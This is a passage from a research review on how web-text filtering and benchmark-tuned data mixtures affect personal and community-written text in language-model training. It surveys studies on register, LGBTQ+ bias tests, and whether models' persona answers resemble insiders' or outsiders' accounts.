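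Models trained only on rewritten pages did worse than those trained on a mix of rewritten and original pages, mainly on tests of everyday common sense. The best mixes contained 60–80% rewritten text.

The originals in a mixture can also be different pages from the ones that were rewritten. In another experiment, Niklaus and colleagues took pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 0 or 1, rewrote them as tutorials, and mixed them with original pages that had scored 4 or 5. A model trained on this mixture averaged 13.0, compared with 11.8 for one trained on the high-scoring originals alone. The tea review and the haiku post would both have been in the low-scoring group, so the model would be trained on their content, but only in tutorial form.

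## Training experiments with personal and community-written text

To find out what a model loses when a filter removes personal writing, researchers have to train models with and without that writing. Nobody appears to have trained two otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in how many first-person accounts they contain. In a few experiments that come close, some researchers trained models on one type of text at a time, and others gave finished models extra training on either tweets or news about the same group.

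### Models trained on one type of text

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each of a dozen kinds of web text. They took English pages from HPLT, a large web collection in which a classifier had already labeled each page by register. Register is a linguist's term for the kind of language used in a particular situation, such as a recipe or an interview. They chose a version that had been deduplicated but otherwise only lightly cleaned, because cleaning rules might have removed more of some registers than others.

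Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some repetition for the rarest kinds of text. The researchers gave every model the same nine multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would average about 31%.

| Training text | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both instructions and information | Pages with both labels | 46.5% |
| All types, in their natural proportions | – | 45.7% |
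| Description | Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7% |
| Instructions | Recipes, how-to pages | 44.7% |
| Narrative | News and blogs | 44.1% |
| Information | Wikis, information sites | 43.7% |
| Discussion | Forums | 43.1% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 42.2% |
| News only | News articles | 41.8% |
| Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 39.3% |

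Opinion came fourth, level with instructions and a point ahead of wikis and information sites. News did poorly, scoring three points below opinion. Each score comes from a single training run, so gaps of less than a point may be due to chance, but the three-point gap is less likely to be. A developer who judged text only by these tests would have no reason to prefer news reports to reviews and opinion blogs.

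The opinion category isn't the same as first-person accounts, however. It includes sermons and product reviews, while a diary would probably count as narrative. The narrative category doesn't match first-person accounts either, because it mixes blogs with news. Most of it appears to be news (about 404 billion of 545 billion tokens, by the researchers' counts), yet the narrative model scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on news alone. The gain came from either the blogs or the greater variety. Myntti and colleagues didn't train a model only on blogs, which would have settled this.

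The narrative model did well on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. A typical question might describe a man who forgets his sister's birthday and ask how she is likely to feel. The model also did well at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but it barely beat guessing on the harder of two sets of school science questions. Opinion text also helped with social situations, pronouns, and everyday common sense.

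The effect on social questions was small. Between the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, and the last, no model's score on Social IQa rose by more than about three percentage points. The model trained on pages of instructions and information gained about as much as the one trained on narrative pages.

Myntti and colleagues then combined the better types in equal parts, adding one type at a time.

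| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions, description, and pages of both instructions and information | 46.6% |
| The same plus opinion | 47.5% |
| The same plus opinion and narrative | 47.2% |
| The same plus opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4% |
| The same plus opinion, narrative, discussion and spoken | 46.5% |

The model trained on the mixture with opinion beat one trained on FineWeb, which scored 46.6%. Adding forum discussions seems to have lowered the score, but the training budget stayed at 100 billion tokens, so each added type of text displaced some of the others. The discussions may have done harm, or they may only have been less useful than the text they replaced.

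The model trained on song lyrics and poems scored lowest, at 35.8%. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of the nine tests measures any ability with poetry. The tests also don't measure any ability with people's accounts of themselves. A model trained on memoirs by deaf writers might describe deafness much more accurately than one trained on news, but that accuracy wouldn't change its score on these tests.

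### Mixtures tuned to a benchmark

The choice of test also affects which text looks worth keeping. Wettig and colleagues labeled web pages by topic and format, then used those labels to search for the mixture that would best prepare a model for a given test. They targeted MMLU, the set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, the test on everyday scenes.

The researchers drew up 512 random mixtures of topics and trained a tiny 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to the test questions. They then fitted a regression that estimates this result from a mixture's proportions, and used it to search for the proportions with the best estimate. No category could exceed 6.5 times its natural share. They repeated the procedure for formats. To check the method, they held back 50 mixtures and found correlations between 0.86 and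 0.94 between the estimated and actual rankings.

The table gives some of the resulting shares, in percent.

| Category | Pool | Tuned to MMLU | Tuned to HellaSwag | Tuned to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | | | |
| Social life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
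| **Formats** | | | | |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 |
| News article | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Interviews and other transcripts | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The mixture for MMLU contains almost no pages about family, friends and relationships, while the mixture for HellaSwag contains a larger share of them than the pool does. Wettig and colleagues conclude that what developers call data quality depends on the tests they choose. They also warn that the proportions come from fairly few runs of small models and may not suit larger ones.

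### Do the usual tests protect groups' accounts of themselves?

These results suggest that a filter could remove all of a group's writing about itself without lowering any test score, because the usual tests don't cover how members of any group understand themselves. Developers choose filters and mixtures by these scores, so they would have no reason to notice the loss.

The claim about developers is well supported. Hugging Face chose FineWeb-Edu's cutoff by test scores, and DCLM's organizers chose their examples of good text the same way. The tests used in *Olmo 3* emphasize science, medicine, mathematics and code. They include Social IQa, but only as one of eleven results in a group of tests outside science. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, divides the DCLM corpus into Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics and compares mixtures on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common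 sense.

Wettig and colleagues' results suggest that a developer watching Social IQa scores would miss the near-total removal of pages about family and friends. They trained models on their tuned mixtures and tested them on nine benchmarks, including Social IQa. The model trained on the topic mixture for MMLU, which had almost no pages about social life, scored 48.8% on Social IQa. The model trained on the topic mixture for HellaSwag, where such pages made up 6.1%, scored 47.6%. When the researchers tuned topics and formats together, the order reversed, with 48.3% for the MMLU mixture and 50.3% for the HellaSwag one, so gaps of this size are probably mostly noise.

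Tuning the mixture to MMLU raised the share of personal blogs from 22.9% to 26.4%, which counts against at least the simplest form of the argument. Tuning to a test that doesn't measure how people see themselves can still raise the share of blogs for other reasons, perhaps because many blogs explain things.

The blogs in such a mixture would be about different subjects, however. When Wettig and colleagues combined their two sets of labels, they assumed that topic and format are independent. On that assumption, multiplying the shares gives a rough figure for each kind of blog:

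blogs about social life in the pool: 0.229 × 0.048 ≈ 1.1%

blogs about social life, tuned to MMLU: 0.264 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03%

blogs about health in the pool: 0.229 × 0.065 ≈ 1.5%

blogs about health, tuned to MMLU: 0.264 × 0.140 ≈ 3.7%

A widow's blog about living alone would almost certainly be left out, while a patient's blog about dialysis would have a better chance than before. Both are first-person accounts, but selection depends on whether their subject comes up in exams, regardless of how well either writer describes her life.

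Tuning a mixture to one more test can also change which text is kept. Social life makes up 5.1% of the mixture tuned to both MMLU and HellaSwag, slightly more than its share of the pool and about four times its share of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects. Wettig and colleagues combined this mixture with that classifier. The mixture set how much text to take from each category, and the classifier picked the pages. The model's HellaSwag score rose from 56.0% to 62.5%, and its average over nine tests rose from 54.2% to 56.2%. Developers might protect writing in which groups describe themselves in the same way, by tuning to a test of it. The classifier would still pick the most school-like pages in each category, so it could choose an article on grief over a diary.

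The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. The usual tests give no reason to remove personal writing from a corpus or to keep it, so whether it stays depends on which other features of text raise test scores.

### Experiments on stories and regional language

Researchers know even less about what personal narrative, as distinct from blogs in general, contributes to a model. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes the effect of narrative in pretraining data on how models handle stories as "largely uninvestigated". Johnson and colleagues measured perspective in the Dolma corpus and found so much variation within each source, topic and format that these labels are a poor substitute for measuring narrative directly. For instance, doubling the number of blogs in a corpus would not double every quality that people associate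 with stories. They suggest training models on mixtures with controlled amounts of each quality, but leave that to future work.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) gave existing models further training on text from Québec and tested whether they had learned the province's regional French expressions. The researchers removed one genre at a time and used more of the others to keep the total amount of training the same. Removing literary texts lowered a 1.35-billion-parameter model's score on regional expressions from 33.7% to 28.3%. Removing Wikipedia, which was twice the size of the literary collection, made no difference. Grammar scores hardly changed whichever genre was removed.

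Regional expressions are a kind of insider knowledge, and the encyclopedia made no detectable contribution to the model's knowledge of them in this experiment. But the text that did contribute was literature, a formal genre often written in the third person. For this group at least, published books preserved local language better than casual writing did. Informal text even seemed to do some harm, since the model's score at judging whether film reviews were favorable rose from 53.1% to 65.0% when the researchers removed it.

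### A bias test based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people

Felkner, Jang and colleagues set out to compare text by members of a group with text about them. They proposed the idea in 2022 and tested it more fully in *WinoQueer* (2023). They expected a model to show less bias against lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people after extra training on their own writing about themselves than after extra training on news coverage of them.

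To measure bias, they first surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults recruited through university mailing lists, community chat groups and social media. They asked respondents which stereotypes about their gender or sexuality had harmed them. They drew 182 phrases from the answers and combined these with sentence templates, names, pronouns and identity words to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. Each pair applies the same stereotype to queer people in one sentence and to people who are straight or not transgender in the other. For example, one pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

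The test compares how probable a model finds the words that the two sentences share, in this case "people are sinful":

sentence score = Σ log P(shared word | its context)

bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the sentence about queer people scores higher) / (all pairs)

For models such as GPT-2, which predict one word after another, the context is everything earlier in the sentence, while for models such as BERT, which fill in gaps, it is the rest of the sentence. A bias score of 50 is neutral. A score of 70 means that in 70% of the pairs, the model finds the stereotype more probable when it is about queer people. A tiny difference in probability counts as much as a large one.

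All 20 models in the study scored above 50 before any extra training, with results from 56 to 80 and an average of 66.5.

### Tweets against news

Felkner and colleagues then fine-tuned 16 of the models, which means they continued training them on a small amount of new text. They trained one version of each model on about 4.3 million tweets on LGBTQ+ subjects and another on 118,894 articles from the American national news media. Each collection had about 4.1 million sentences and ran from 2015 to 2022.

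The researchers later found a bug in their evaluation code and published corrected results. The table shows the corrected bias scores for some of the models.

| Model | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 74.5 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.2 | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| BART-base | 79.8 | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 | 68.3 | 49.8 | 45.1 |
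| GPT-2 XL | 66.2 | 65.3 | 36.7 |
| BLOOM-560m | 65.1 | 73.9 | 42.5 |
| **Average of all 16** | **66.5** | **57.2** | **49.5** |

Tweets gave a lower score than news in 14 of the 16 models. On average, news lowered the score by 9.3 points and tweets by 17.0. (The paper prints slightly larger drops, 10.3 and 18.0, because of an arithmetic error for one model.)

A lower score isn't always better, though. After training on tweets, half of the models scored below 50, meaning they assigned the stereotypes a higher probability when they were about straight people. The average of 49.5 is close to 50 only because scores above and below 50 cancel out. The average distance from 50 fell from 16.5 points to 7.5 after training on tweets and 9.2 after training on news, so tweets still have the advantage, but a much smaller one. Tweets brought ten models closer to 50 than news did, and news did better for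 the other six.

The benefits also varied between groups. For most identities, training on tweets lowered the scores more than training on news did, but news worked better for sentences with the words "queer" and "nonbinary". For asexual people, the average score was worse after training on news than before any extra training.

*Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an earlier pilot study, reported more mixed results for four models. The researchers wrote its test sentences themselves, without a survey. Training on tweets worked slightly better than training on news for the smaller version of BERT, but slightly worse for the larger one. Two versions of a related model, SpanBERT, scored just below 50 beforehand, and training on news pushed both above 50. The researchers took this as a sign that mainstream coverage uses more homophobic language than queer people on Twitter do.

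### Who wrote the tweets?

Felkner and colleagues describe the tweets as text by community members, but they didn't check who had written them. They found the tweets by searching for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, #DontSayGay and #stonewall, and for the bill numbers of legislation restricting transgender people's rights. Sympathetic politicians, campaign groups and companies celebrating Pride month might also use these hashtags. The researchers acknowledge that the collection probably contains some irrelevant tweets and spam. They didn't check the journalists' identities either, and queer reporters may well have written some of the news articles.

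Even the tweets by members are probably not mostly first-person accounts. People who use a hashtag about a bill are usually arguing for or against it. A reader learns little from a tweet like "Call your senator today" about how the writer understands herself.

Supportive slogans could lower the bias score no matter who wrote them. If a model reads thousands of tweets in which "trans" comes just before "rights", hostile words will become less probable after "trans". News reports on the same bills often repeat some of the hostile claims because they quote opponents of trans rights. The words for the majority may also affect the score, since "cisgender" and "straight" are probably more common in writing by and for queer people than elsewhere, and often appear there in complaints. This could help explain why so many models scored below 50.

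Tweets and news also differ in length, formality and vocabulary, and the researchers used broader search terms for news because the narrow ones found too few articles. Isolating the effect of authorship would require holding these factors constant. For example, a researcher could compare tweets about the same bill by people whose profiles say they are queer with tweets by people whose profiles say they are allies, or compare a gay magazine's reports on a court case with a national newspaper's.

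Fine-tuning is also a poor proxy for filtering. The last text a model trains on has an unusually large effect on it, so a few million sentences can shift the model much more at that point than if they were scattered through trillions of tokens. The models were small and old even in 2023. The largest fine-tuned one was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019.

Finally, the test measures whether a model repeats certain insults. A model could score exactly 50 and still produce nothing accurate about how asexual people describe their relationships. The survey drew on members' knowledge, but it asked them for the false beliefs that other people hold about them.

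### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of tweets with news. Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, wanted to use both collections on newer models but couldn't recover the tweets because Twitter had closed its research access in 2023. They downloaded 91,805 of the news articles, a little over half of the published list.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these articles, adjusting fewer than 0.1% of the weights, and used a version of the test with more identity words.

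| Model | Gender identity, before | After news | Sexual orientation, before | After news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 43.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 44.1 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 21.1 | 65.2 | 33.8 |

Training on news alone lowered these scores by between 16 and 54 points. Most of these drops were larger than those from tweets in the older models, although the newer models also started with higher scores. Menke and Hagendorff describe the articles as journalism by outsiders and call for larger collections of text by queer authors. Their results nevertheless suggest that a model can score much lower on this test without training on insider accounts.

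The score can also be crude. For one model, the score for "demisexual" (someone who feels attraction only after forming a close bond) fell from 99 to 2. The model went from nearly always assigning a higher probability to the stereotypes when they were about demisexual people to nearly always doing so when they were about straight people. It seems unlikely that the model had learned anything so definite about either group from the news articles.

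Researchers have since adapted the test for Dutch models (*WinoQueer-NL*, 2026) and for models trained further on people's preferences between answers (*The Root Shapes the Fruit*, 2024). Neither paper compares text by community members with text by outsiders.

Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, fine-tuned eight small models on 2,208 posts from queer and queer-friendly servers on the social network Mastodon, together with articles on queer subjects from the left-wing German newspaper *taz*. They didn't test the two sources separately. Even if the posts averaged 100 words each, they would make up less than 5% of the collection's 4.9 million words, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of the newspaper articles.

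Morch and Braun tested the models on a German translation of WinoQueer and on 387 new pairs they wrote from a survey of 103 German-speaking queer people. Before fine-tuning, the models averaged 49.3 on the translation, which looks almost unbiased, and 56.3 on the new pairs. Fine-tuning lowered these averages by 1.3 and 9.6 points, but the effect varied widely. One model's score on the translation rose by 17 points, and another's score on the new pairs rose by 14.

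The gap between the two tests may matter more than the effect of the training, because a developer who relied on the translated test would have concluded that these models had almost no bias to correct. The German respondents often reported hearing that they were going through a phase, or that they were queer only because of the media or for attention. Over a quarter of the identity mentions in the new pairs are of nonbinary people, versus under 4% in the translation. Morch and Braun caution that the new set is small and its scores less stable, but they suspect that translated sentences don't trigger some stereotypes that German texts express in their own idioms.

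## Whether models answer as insiders or outsiders

A model can stop repeating insults about a group, which WinoQueer measures, and still describe its members the way outsiders would. Wang and colleagues tested for this by having models answer as members of various groups, then comparing the answers with those of real members and of non-members imagining what a member would say. For some groups, the models' answers were more like the non-members' answers.

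### How the comparison worked

The study covered 16 identities in the United States, including White people, Black women, non-binary people, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. In July and August 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, the same questions. They told each model to "speak from the perspective of" someone with the identity and collected 100 answers to each question.

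One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two others were about political opinions on the topics where a national survey had found the largest differences between the groups. For disability, these were immigration and climate change. Some participants also did annotation tasks, rewording complaints in a positive way or judging whether messages were toxic.

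The answers were free text, so the researchers needed a way to measure how close two answers are. They removed phrases that give the identity away, such as "as a woman", and then used six measures. Two of them compare wording:

distance = 1 − (words and word pairs in both answers) / (words and word pairs in either answer)

For example, "People assume I need help" and "People assume I can't work" share three words and two pairs of neighboring words, out of 13 distinct words and pairs. The distance between them is 1 − 5/13, or 0.62. One measure averages this distance over all the human answers, and another uses only the closest human answer. Two more do the same for distance in meaning, using an embedding model, as FineWeb-Edu's classifier does. The last two rate each answer on a five-point scale, such as how hard it makes life in the group sound, and compare the ratings of the models' answers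 with those of the people's answers.

Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for each identity on the first question and 48 on the two political questions combined. The table counts the comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to non-members.

| Identity | What life in the group is like | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
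| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The political results were weaker for White people and people with impaired vision, and equally strong for non-binary people. For women and for Generation Z, the models sounded more like non-members in just over half of the political comparisons. The effect did not appear in the annotation tasks because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

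In an extreme case, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration in the voice of a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person's views on immigration probably rest on much the same considerations as anyone else's and may have nothing to do with eyesight.

### How firm the result is

The 24 comparisons aren't fully independent, because all six measures use the same answers. Members' own answers also often didn't differ significantly from non-members', and in those cases the fact that a model was closer to one set may mean little.

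Models and non-members may seem similar partly because both leave out personal anecdotes. Wang and colleagues mention that many participants' answers, such as those about being non-binary, were full of them. A non-member has no such anecdotes to tell, and a model tends to write in general terms. Their answers could therefore be similar even if everything the model wrote was accurate.

Some participants apparently had a chatbot write their answers. One researcher read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that six of the people imagining a non-binary person had done this, compared with two of the non-binary participants. For women, the count was eight non-members and no members, while for men it was higher among members. The researchers found no reliable way to filter these answers out, so they left them in. Even a few chatbot answers from non-members could make models look more like non-members,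 especially on the measures that use only the closest answer.

The researchers' wording became more cautious. Their workshop paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (2024), gave the reason that models "cannot portray identity groups", but the title of the full study says only that models "can" misportray them.

The evidence that models' answers vary too little is firmer. On nearly every measure and for nearly every identity, all four models' answers varied less than people's. In 100 answers on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the points. When speaking as non-binary people, the models often described having their pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group used "they", though one real participant used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4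 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

### Text by a group and text about it

Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because web text rarely records who wrote it. Suppose a blind man posts a complaint about a delayed train without mentioning that he is blind, while a magazine article about blindness mentions it in every paragraph. A model learns what tends to follow the words "a blind person" mainly from texts like the article. The man's post may be in the corpus too, but nothing in it connects his perspective to the label a researcher later puts in a prompt.

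This should matter most for groups that outsiders name more often than members do. White Americans rarely mention their own race because they tend to see it as the norm, so people of other races may write much of the text that mentions that someone is white. Outsiders also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

Wang and colleagues used finished models and had no versions trained on differently filtered text, so their results can't show that filtering caused any of the gap. But a filter could make the problem worse. Consider a hypothetical pool of 1,000 equally long pages about blindness, with 400 blogs by blind people and 600 knowledge articles by sighted people. At the keep rates that Wettig and colleagues' figures imply, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would keep about 44 of the blogs and 378 of the articles, reducing the insiders' share from 40% to 10%. DCLM's classifier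 would reduce it to 28%. This example is extreme, since insiders also write articles and outsiders also write blogs. Even without a filter, a model couldn't identify which 400 pages blind people had written.

The result for White people is hard to explain by filtering. It was the strongest of all on the question about life in the group, yet White Americans' writing is plentiful on the web, and the filters in earlier sections did not single it out for removal. A shortage of text in which White people discuss being White would fit the result better, and that shortage probably exists before any filter runs.

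### Scarce text and chat training

For other groups, the shortage may be more general. Wang and colleagues point to the 37% of the world's people who have never been online, and to cultures that pass on knowledge by word of mouth. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) reports that most of the Native American and Pacific Islander nations it checked for were never named in stories written by older models.

But models also make cultural errors that missing training text can't explain. For *TALES* (2025), people from across India helped classify cultural errors in model-written stories, and expert annotators then checked a larger set. The models could often answer separate questions about a culture correctly but didn't use the same information when writing stories set in it.

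Training after pretraining could also be responsible. Developers train models to hold conversations and to prefer answers that people rate highly, which may favor polite generalities. Wang and colleagues included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored because its developer had removed moralizing answers from its training data. The model misportrayed the same three groups, which is evidence that safety training isn't the only cause. But all four models had some form of chat training, so the study can't separate its effects from those of pretraining.

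Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, blame chat training more directly. They had models rewrite Reddit sentences about autism twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person addressing other neurotypical people. Most models produced nearly the same text for both. The autistic versions shared slightly less wording with the originals (a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1), and both versions kept the meaning equally well.

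The researchers argue that the failures depended on how developers had trained each model, not on its size. Their evidence is thin because they attribute each type of failure to only one or two models, all small, and didn't compare any model before and after chat training. Many outputs contained only a heading or a description of the task, which suggests that these models had trouble following the instructions, regardless of what they had learned about autistic people.

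### Names, interviews and other prompts

The wording of the prompt affects the answers, and researchers can test this without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black woman" with names distinctive of a group in US records, such as Ebony Washington and Darnell Pierre. This usually moved the answers closer to those of Black men and women, but not all the way, and there were exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White people, and they can't help for impaired vision, which no name signals.

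So changing the prompt can move the same model's answers closer to insiders' or further from them. At least some insider knowledge must have survived filtering and pretraining, but the label alone doesn't bring it out. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, because people often sign their writing with a name but seldom with their race.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine types of prompt on five open models. Some prompts gave an instruction such as "You are a Hispanic woman". Others presented the same facts as an interview, with questions about race and gender already answered. When prompts used either the interview format or a name, the models' self-descriptions contained fewer words that set a group apart and were usually more varied.

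The effect could be large. When the prompt simply told OLMo-2-32B that it was a Hispanic man, woman or nonbinary person, it wrote 72% of its self-descriptions mainly in a language other than English, although the instructions were in English. With the interview format, it wrote none that way. Lutz and colleagues assumed that race and gender alone shouldn't make people's self-descriptions very different. That is reasonable, but they had no self-descriptions by real people to check it against.

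The models' answers to opinion surveys could be compared with real people's. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from a group's actual answers was 0.14 with a direct instruction, 0.14 with names but no interview format, and 0.12 with an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Two of the largest models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than random, because they put nearly all their probability on one option where real groups disagree.

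Part of that failure may come from how researchers measured the models' opinions. Lutz and colleagues used the probability that a model gives each option. Stanford University (2025) describes work by Meister and colleagues in which such probabilities matched human disagreement poorly. The match was better when they asked a model to simulate 30 people's answers or estimate the distribution of answers. A model may be able to describe a group's disagreement and still give the same answer every time someone asks it to speak as a member.

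### Self-descriptions by people and by newer models

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared newer models' answers with people's own. They asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, and their values, hopes and skills. They then gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, with prompts that matched each participant's race and, in some versions, age, gender, occupation and other details. The participants included 22 American Indian or Alaska Native people, a group that such studies often leave out.

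The table gives a selection from the 15 most characteristic words in each set of answers.

| Group | Models' words | People's words |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | heritage, ancestors, traditions, wisdom | people, time, try, help |
| Black | African, Atlanta, resilience, vibrant | people, work, want, family |
| Hispanic | heritage, abuela, roots, vibrant | people, work, day, things |
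| White | community, work, local, skills | people, work, home, think |

Human participants used much the same words whatever their race, but the models used distinct words for each minority. The models' answers were also more cheerful. Their answers for Hispanic people averaged 0.81 on an automatic measure of positive feeling, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants' own answers. In an example from Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, a model speaking as a 50-year-old African American woman mentioned gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. The real participants talked about topics such as work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

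The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because their prompts named a race, whereas the survey just asked people to describe themselves. A Native American participant might well have written more about ancestors if the question had mentioned them. Still, race dominated the models' answers even when the prompt also gave a job, an age and a relationship status. The study shows that the models' portraits differ from self-descriptions, but it doesn't show that they resemble outsiders' portraits, because it had no group of outsiders imitating members.

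*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) offers evidence that models answer as outsiders. It surveyed English speakers, only 2% of whom were nonbinary, about how warm and competent various groups seem. GPT and LLaMA models rated the groups more positively overall but in the same pattern, with nonbinary people set apart from the rest. The models had therefore picked up the general public's view of nonbinary people, though the study doesn't compare that view with how nonbinary people see themselves.

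### What autistic people think of the answers

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied how models advise autistic people, which is a different task from speaking as one. They wrote dilemmas, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day, based on 12 stereotypes and collected 345,000 answers from six models. In half of the main comparison, the user mentioned being autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised turning down social invitations 74% of the time when the user mentioned being autistic and 16% when the user didn't. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dates and new experiences.

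Stereotypes explained only part of this. In other prompts, users directly claimed a stereotypical trait, such as having poor social skills. The advice for those users often shifted differently from the advice for autistic users, with average correlations between 0.01 and 0.33.

Eleven autistic adults then judged some of the answers. One called the advice "neurotypical advice for autistics", which is close to what Wang and colleagues mean by an outsider's imitation. Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while a third thought that answer made some sense. One participant welcomed cautious advice because being pushed could lead to burnout, and another planned to tell ChatGPT about her autism right after the interview. These disagreements make it hard to treat any single answer as the insiders' view.

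In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) ran 120 simulated group projects in which GPT-4o-mini played all four members, one of them autistic. In interviews afterwards, the non-autistic characters tended to describe themselves as responsible for accommodating the autistic one, who came across as struggling. The researchers contrast this with the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and both have to adjust. A corpus with more writing by autistic people might contain more of the double empathy view, but the experiment didn't examine training data.

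### Judgments by disabled, transgender and Indigenous people

Disabled people's verdicts on models are mixed too. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites focus groups in which disabled participants found models' output reductive and subtly offensive, and another study in which disabled participants found models' explanations of ableism (prejudice against disabled people) "cold, calculated, and condescending". In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in the United States and India rated hurtful comments and explained their ratings, and models' explanations largely lacked the attitudes they mentioned. But the American participants often objected to comments that the Indian participants took as sincere encouragement, so a model that matched one group of insiders would have misrepresented the other.

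The best result for models comes from Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. They asked trained members of the disability community and GPT-4o to mark and explain ableist language, then had disabled participants evaluate both versions. The participants agreed with both equally but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human explanations. Spotting ableist language is an annotation task, and Wang and colleagues also found no gap on annotation tasks in 2023.

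Non-binary and transgender participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) complained that ChatGPT focused on marginalization at the expense of individuality. One said that it never seemed to include a transgender character unless someone asked for one. The focus on marginalization resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that models speaking as non-binary people kept returning to the same hardship.

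Studies in which Indigenous people judge models' descriptions of them appear to be rare. *Mod-Guide* (2026) presents a system that explains why a comment might offend minorities in Bangladesh. The researchers recruited one expert from the Hindu minority and one from the Indigenous ethnic minorities. The system can look up passages in a collection of texts about these communities before it answers. In one case, an evaluator preferred the answer based on such passages because it gave a more nuanced account of why some Hindus worship idols. Two experts can't establish much, but the method is promising for small groups because it supplies the relevant text when the system answers and so doesn't depend on what a filter kept.

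### Where models match people well

Models can predict some kinds of human behavior accurately. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) includes a table of earlier research, with positive results for American political attitudes and voting and negative ones such as Wang and colleagues'.

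These findings are compatible. The successful studies mostly compared averages or multiple-choice answers, while Wang and colleagues compared individual free-text answers to questions on which groups tend to differ. A model might correctly predict that 60% of a group supports a policy and still give reasons that few of the group's members would give.

Models also do better when they have a person's own account. *UXAgent* (2025) cites a simulation of 1,052 individuals that predicted their answers to a social science survey with 85% accuracy. Lutz and colleagues note that the study's prompts included material from interviews with the participants. In effect, the researchers gave the model a long first-person account of each person, so the result is weak evidence of what the model had learned from pretraining.

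How closely a simulation seems to match a person can also depend on who is judging. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers and seven acquaintances chose between a real person's answers and simulated ones. The strangers chose some of the simulations at least as often as the real answers, while the acquaintances chose the real answers most often. The panels were very small, but the results suggest that a developer who asks outsiders to judge a portrait of a group could get approval that members wouldn't give.

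### Has the gap narrowed?

There is no good evidence that it has, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of members, imitators and models with newer systems. Most later studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

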